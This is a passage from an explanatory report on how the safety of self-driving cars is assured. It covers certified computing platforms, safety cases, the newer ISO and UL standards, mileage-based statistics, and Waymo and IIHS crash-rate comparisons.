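The security target, the document that defined the evaluation, specifies that each virtual machine has private memory the others can't access, and that only the two partners in a communication channel can read or change the channel's data (NVIDIA, 2025). The hypervisor receives its configuration at start-up and can't change it afterwards, which preserves the old practice of static allocation on a very large chip.

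The timing guarantees are much weaker. The hypervisor "does not fully guarantee temporal isolation beyond normal time slicing and scheduling", and it doesn't guarantee that its functions will stay available. This is compatible with NVIDIA's *Service Architecture*, which lists time partitioning among the platform's features, because a hypervisor can divide processor time without preventing delays in shared memory. A security evaluation also has a different purpose from ISO 26262, so the ASIL D certificate may rest on further timing requirements. A carmaker would look for these in the safety manual and SEooC specification that NVIDIA supplies to customers.

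NVIDIA has since made the next generation of DriveOS, now called Halos Core, part of a larger package, Halos OS. In a 2026 post, NVIDIA says Halos Core complies with ASIL D and includes safety-certified support for CUDA and TensorRT, but does not name an assessor for these claims. Other parts of Halos OS schedule applications and provide rule-based safety functions, such as automatic emergency braking, as guardrails for the driving model.

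NVIDIA also runs a laboratory that inspects how customers have integrated their products with Halos. ANAB, a US accreditation body, has accredited the laboratory, but the platform's supplier owns it. Outside certification agencies use its reports when deciding whether to grant final approval.

### How much a certified platform solves

Certified platforms remove much of the work behind the scaling argument, because a carmaker no longer has to analyse millions of lines of system software. If ten carmakers shared the $300 million in NVIDIA's Linux estimate, each would pay $30 million. A certified CUDA library also comes with the evidence about NVIDIA's closed software that a carmaker can't produce itself.

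Timing is harder to delegate to a platform supplier. Suppose a planner has a reserved core and a 40-millisecond budget, all of which it normally uses. A new perception network then increases memory traffic and delays each of the planner's 200,000 memory accesses by 100 nanoseconds, so the planner now needs 60 milliseconds. The hypervisor has kept every other program off the planner's core and out of its memory, as its certificate requires, but the planner still misses its deadline. NVIDIA couldn't have tested for this, because the carmaker chose both programs.

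The certificate also doesn't cover the driving model's decisions. Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* reported in October 2026 that six companies were building self-driving vehicles on NVIDIA's Hyperion platform. None was yet running a full commercial service on public roads with these projects, and most of the projects still needed regulatory approval.

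Defenders of the platforms can reply that carmakers have always combined certified components with their own programs. A brake controller's operating system doesn't come with a timing bound for the brake program either. But on a well-documented microcontroller, the carmaker's engineers can calculate that bound themselves. On a chip like Orin or Thor, they also need to know how the GPU schedules tasks and how the memory system handles competing requests. Neither company can complete the timing analysis alone, because NVIDIA has that information and the carmaker has the workload.

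## Safety evidence for the whole vehicle

If neither the chip maker nor the carmaker can complete the timing analysis, a developer can instead look for evidence of safety in how the finished car behaves. Some engineers would still test components but rely mostly on how often the whole car crashes. Developers usually combine both kinds of evidence in a safety case.

### A claim, its argument and its evidence

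A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as that the car poses no unreasonable risk in a particular city, and divides it into narrower claims until a test, calculation or record can support each one.

One narrow claim might be that if the driving computer freezes while the car is travelling at 15 metres a second on a dry street, the car will stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle ahead. The argument is that a watchdog on a separate microcontroller starts braking within 150 milliseconds, during which the car travels up to 2.25 metres. The car then needs another 22.5 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and a checker rejects any trajectory that leaves less than the total of 24.75 metres for stopping. The evidence could include a static timing bound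 for the microcontroller's code, brake tests, and records of 3,000 tests in which engineers froze the computer at random moments.

Reviewers then look for ways the claim could be false even if all the evidence is sound. For example, a watchdog can miss a planner that works from old camera frames, so the developer would have to add a claim about timestamps and support it with evidence.

Safety claims about the whole car are hard to connect to its parts. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2022), in *The missing link*, point out that safety cases for automated driving set requirements for the whole system but lack the argument linking these to performance requirements for components. For example, a perception team can't work out from the claim that the car rarely hits pedestrians how many frames in a row its detector may miss one. At ten frames a second and 15 metres a second, five missed frames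 use up 7.5 metres of stopping distance. Salay and colleagues propose a template for deriving component requirements step by step and tried it in a detailed case study.

A safety case can also be unreliable if the people preparing it have already decided that the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case and concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

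### What the newer standards add

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out because they arise without a malfunction, such as low sun blinding a camera. Developers look for conditions that could trigger such a hazard, then improve the design or restrict where the car may drive. They must also search for dangerous situations nobody has thought of yet, partly by driving on real roads.

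ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals with AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can produce faster than a full standard. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, explain that it addresses "output insufficiency", a dangerous wrong output caused by how developers trained or specified a model rather than by a bug in the code. It also covers the quality of training data, for which ISO 21448 provides no framework. If a dataset fails the criteria, the developers may have to collect new data, retrain the model and verify it again.

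Few companies seem to have adopted ISO/PAS 8800 formally. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 12 industry professionals and researchers for their master's thesis. Some knew the document well, but their organisations mostly had no formal process for conforming to it. The sample is small, and the document was less than two years old at the time.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for safety cases. It lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must address, but lets the developer choose the methods and sets no maximum crash rate. The developer must also keep checking the case's assumptions after release. *Simulation Driven Design and Test* (2021) points out that UL 4600 relies on developers already having a sound way to write requirements for perception, which Salay and colleagues try to provide.

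ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating an automated driving system as a whole. It grew out of a 2019 white paper by 11 companies, including BMW, Volkswagen, Baidu and Intel.

By January 2026, a UN working party had drafted a global regulation on automated driving that would require manufacturers to provide a safety case, undergo an audit of how they manage safety, and report on their cars in use.

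None of these documents replaces ISO 26262. A corrupted GPU result or a missed task deadline is still a malfunction, and the safety case must still include evidence about it.

### How many miles without a death

The simplest safety evidence for a whole car is a long distance driven without a fatal crash. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5 per cent when rN is about 3. After N miles without a fatal crash, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on r is therefore about 3/N.

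In the first half of 2026, the US rate was 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, according to Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, who cites the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would need

N = 3 ÷ (1.02 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 294 million miles

without a fatal crash. With the full-year rate for 2025, which the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) puts at 1.10, the figure is 273 million.

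A car with half the human rate could easily fail this test, because it would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving 294 million miles without a fatal crash. One fatal crash, whoever caused it, raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required distance to 465 million miles.

The human rate also depends on whether one counts deaths, crashes or crashed vehicles. The official figure counts deaths, and the rate of fatal crashes is a little lower because some crashes kill several people. The rate of crashed vehicles is higher than the rate of crashes because a crash often involves two vehicles. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, gives an example from 2022, when US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the comparable human figure is 3.3. Comparing the fleet with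 1.9 instead makes it look almost twice as bad as it is.

*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) notes that miles driven on empty streets are weaker evidence of safety than miles driven in a dense city.

### Ways to get an answer sooner

Simulation can put the car in dangerous situations far more often than the road does. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at close range once per million miles, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1 of 1,000 simulated versions of this event. The predicted rate is one such collision per billion miles, which is too rare to measure by driving. But if pedestrians step out ten times as often as assumed, the true rate is ten times as high. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced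 the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

Such a simulation tests the software's decisions, but it normally runs in a data centre, so it can't show how long the software takes on the car's own chip or what happens when that chip's GPU returns a wrong number. Connecting the car's real computer to a simulator solves part of this problem, but the test then runs no faster than real driving.

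Less severe crashes are more common, so they give a result sooner. An analyst who uses them to draw conclusions about deaths has to assume that the ratio between minor and serious crashes is the same for the software as for people. In Waymo's own data, the ratios differ. Its human benchmark has one crash with a serious injury or death for about every 18 with any injury, while its cars have one for about every 60. This difference favours the software, but a fault that occurs only at high speed could shift the ratio the other way, and there would be hardly any minor crashes to reveal it.

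Software updates weaken the inference further. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* states that, strictly speaking, the system must not change during a statistical test. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, each version drives 24 million miles. If a version has no fatal crashes, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate is 12.5 per 100 million miles, about 12 times the human rate.

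Developers therefore pool data from different versions, which can hide a bad one. Waymo's cars have had about 182 crashes with a reported injury in 271 million miles. If one faulty update had made them no better than human drivers for 2 million of those miles, it would have added about six such crashes. Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool data, even across manufacturers when they study features such as automatic braking, and that recent miles make up most of its total. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the technology's overall benefit, but it doesn't show that a new update is safe. Waymo says it answers that question through its safety case.

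### What the fleet records show

Waymo has published the most data. Waymo (2026) dated its latest results 24 September, and they cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June, in five US metropolitan areas. The crash counts come from reports that the company has to file with NHTSA. Waymo compares them with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same counties, leaving out motorways, and weights the human rate by the districts where its own cars drive. The table shows crashed vehicles per million miles:

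| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes by assuming that 32 per cent go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The airbag figures include no such adjustment and show almost the same reduction as the injury figures, which makes the result more convincing.

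The 95 per cent reduction is based on about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

Waymo produced these results itself, using a method that its researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published in the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day and includes almost no driving in snow. It also compares Waymo's fairly new cars with all human drivers, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. The age of the cars probably explains little of the difference, because a study of insurance claims by Swiss Re and Waymo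 found that Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims even than human drivers in recent models.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, describes its independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the report of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, across all companies, only 22 per cent met this test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

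The overall reduction was 68 per cent, and 81 per cent for crashes with injuries. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) adds that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often. The second figure matters because a car that often braked for no reason would probably be hit from behind more often.

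The crash rate was 76 per cent lower than for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they count different crashes in different years, but the gap shows how much the result depends on which crashes are counted. In Austin, the IIHS found a rate 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, based on a small sample.

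Neither study counts harm that happens without a collision. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) mentions robotaxis that passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles.

Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate. They also show that a driving computer can be too complex for the old methods without being dangerous on the road. But they provide little evidence about other companies' cars. The IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars but couldn't calculate a crash rate, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

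### Apollo's safety requirements

Outsiders can examine the design of an open-source program as well. In *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022), Kochanthara and colleagues assessed the perception system of Apollo 7.0 for use on a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway. They described the road and the conditions in which the car would drive, carried out an ISO 26262-style hazard analysis, and used it to set safety goals. From these goals they derived 58 safety requirements and checked whether Apollo's design fulfilled each one.

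It fulfilled 38 of them. The requirements for traditional software were all met, while most of those specific to machine learning were not.

This suggests that the weak point is the learned part rather than the conventional code around it. If so, applying the old methods more strictly to that code would fix little. When a requirement on a neural network is unmet, engineers need the kind of evidence described in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, such as tests of the training data.

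However, meeting a requirement "at the design level" means only that the design provides for it. The code may still contain errors, and Tabani and colleagues found large gaps when they compared an earlier version of Apollo's code with ISO 26262. A design review also can't show whether the program meets its deadlines on a shared chip, so the 38 fulfilled requirements are no evidence against the timing problem. The count also weights every requirement equally, although one unmet requirement could matter more than ten others.

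### Process evidence and observed performance

Koopman and Wagner argue that evidence about how engineers developed the software remains necessary, because testing can't reach the rarest failures. In a 2016 paper, they imagined a fleet of a million cars that each drive one hour a day. For the fleet to have only one catastrophic computer failure every 1,000 days, each car may fail only once in a billion hours on average. To confirm that rate by driving, a developer would have to test for at least a billion hours and start again after a significant change.

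ISO 26262 accepts a record of past use in place of its development process only in exceptional cases. For ASIL D, the record has to show fewer than one incident per billion hours. By the rule above, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 billion hours without an incident. If Waymo's cars average 15 miles an hour, its 271 million miles amount to 18 million hours. Even if no hardware fault had caused a dangerous failure in that time, the upper bound on the rate of such failures would be 166 FIT, well above the usual hardware target of 10 for ASIL D.

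Engineers can demonstrate much lower failure rates by testing parts of the system separately. If the watchdog worked in all 3,000 freeze tests, it probably fails in no more than one freeze in 1,000. If the computer freezes once in 10,000 hours, the watchdog then misses a freeze at most about once in 10 million hours. Showing this by driving alone would take 30 million hours. The method works only if the freezes in the tests resemble those on the road, which engineers have to judge from the design because crash statistics can't show it.

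Process evidence can also reveal problems that don't show up in a good record. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, US investigators found that an "inadequate safety culture" had contributed to the crash.

People who prioritize observed performance reply that safety work is meant to prevent injuries, and that following component rules is a poor proxy for doing so. No one has measured how much any method in ISO 26262 reduces crashes, while Waymo's data show more than 800 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo also cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

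Waymo itself doesn't rely on performance alone. It says the crash comparison isn't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that it decides before release whether each version is "safe enough", using its safety framework and safety case. Waymo then uses the crash data to check that process.

Others would use strict methods for a small core and statistics for the rest, as in the doer/checker designs. Statistics suit perception errors because they are frequent enough to count and nobody can derive them from the code. A frozen computer or a corrupted brake command is too rare to count, but engineers can analyse a small unit that handles it. Because a small core can't catch every perception error, the claim that the car won't hit a pedestrian still depends mostly on statistics.

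### Would rare faults give a warning?

The disagreement is largely about whether rare timing and hardware faults would show up in fleet data before they hurt someone. If they would, a developer could release the car, monitor it closely and correct problems as they appear. Otherwise, the first sign would be a crash, which only analysis beforehand could prevent.

Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million hours of driving and causes a crash one time in ten. In 18 million hours, about as long as Waymo's cars may have driven, it would occur about twice, and the chance of at least one crash would be only 16 per cent. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year, the same fault would occur 40 times a year and cause four crashes. A small fleet could therefore have a good crash record despite a fault that would regularly injure people in a larger fleet.

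Engineers could learn of the problem from its harmless occurrences if the cars record them. If they recognise it after three occurrences, there is a 73 per cent chance that none of the three caused a crash.

Timing faults are fairly easy to record, because a computer can log every missed deadline and every run that came close. If a new network gradually makes the slowest runs longer, the developer can see this long before anything goes wrong. A sudden change is harder to catch. A careful developer might send an update to 10,000 cars two weeks before the rest. If each car is driven an hour a day, that gives 140,000 hours of driving, which would probably reveal a fault that occurs once in 40,000 hours, but not one that occurs once in 10 million.

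Silent hardware faults appear in the log only if a checksum, a redundant copy or a second network reveals the wrong result. Fleet monitoring therefore depends on some of the same component-level mechanisms it is supposed to make less important.

Outsiders can't yet check whether such warnings occur. IIHS president David Harkey said the present US data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable because someone has to read every crash report. The federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not the miles they drive or missed computing deadlines that don't lead to a crash.
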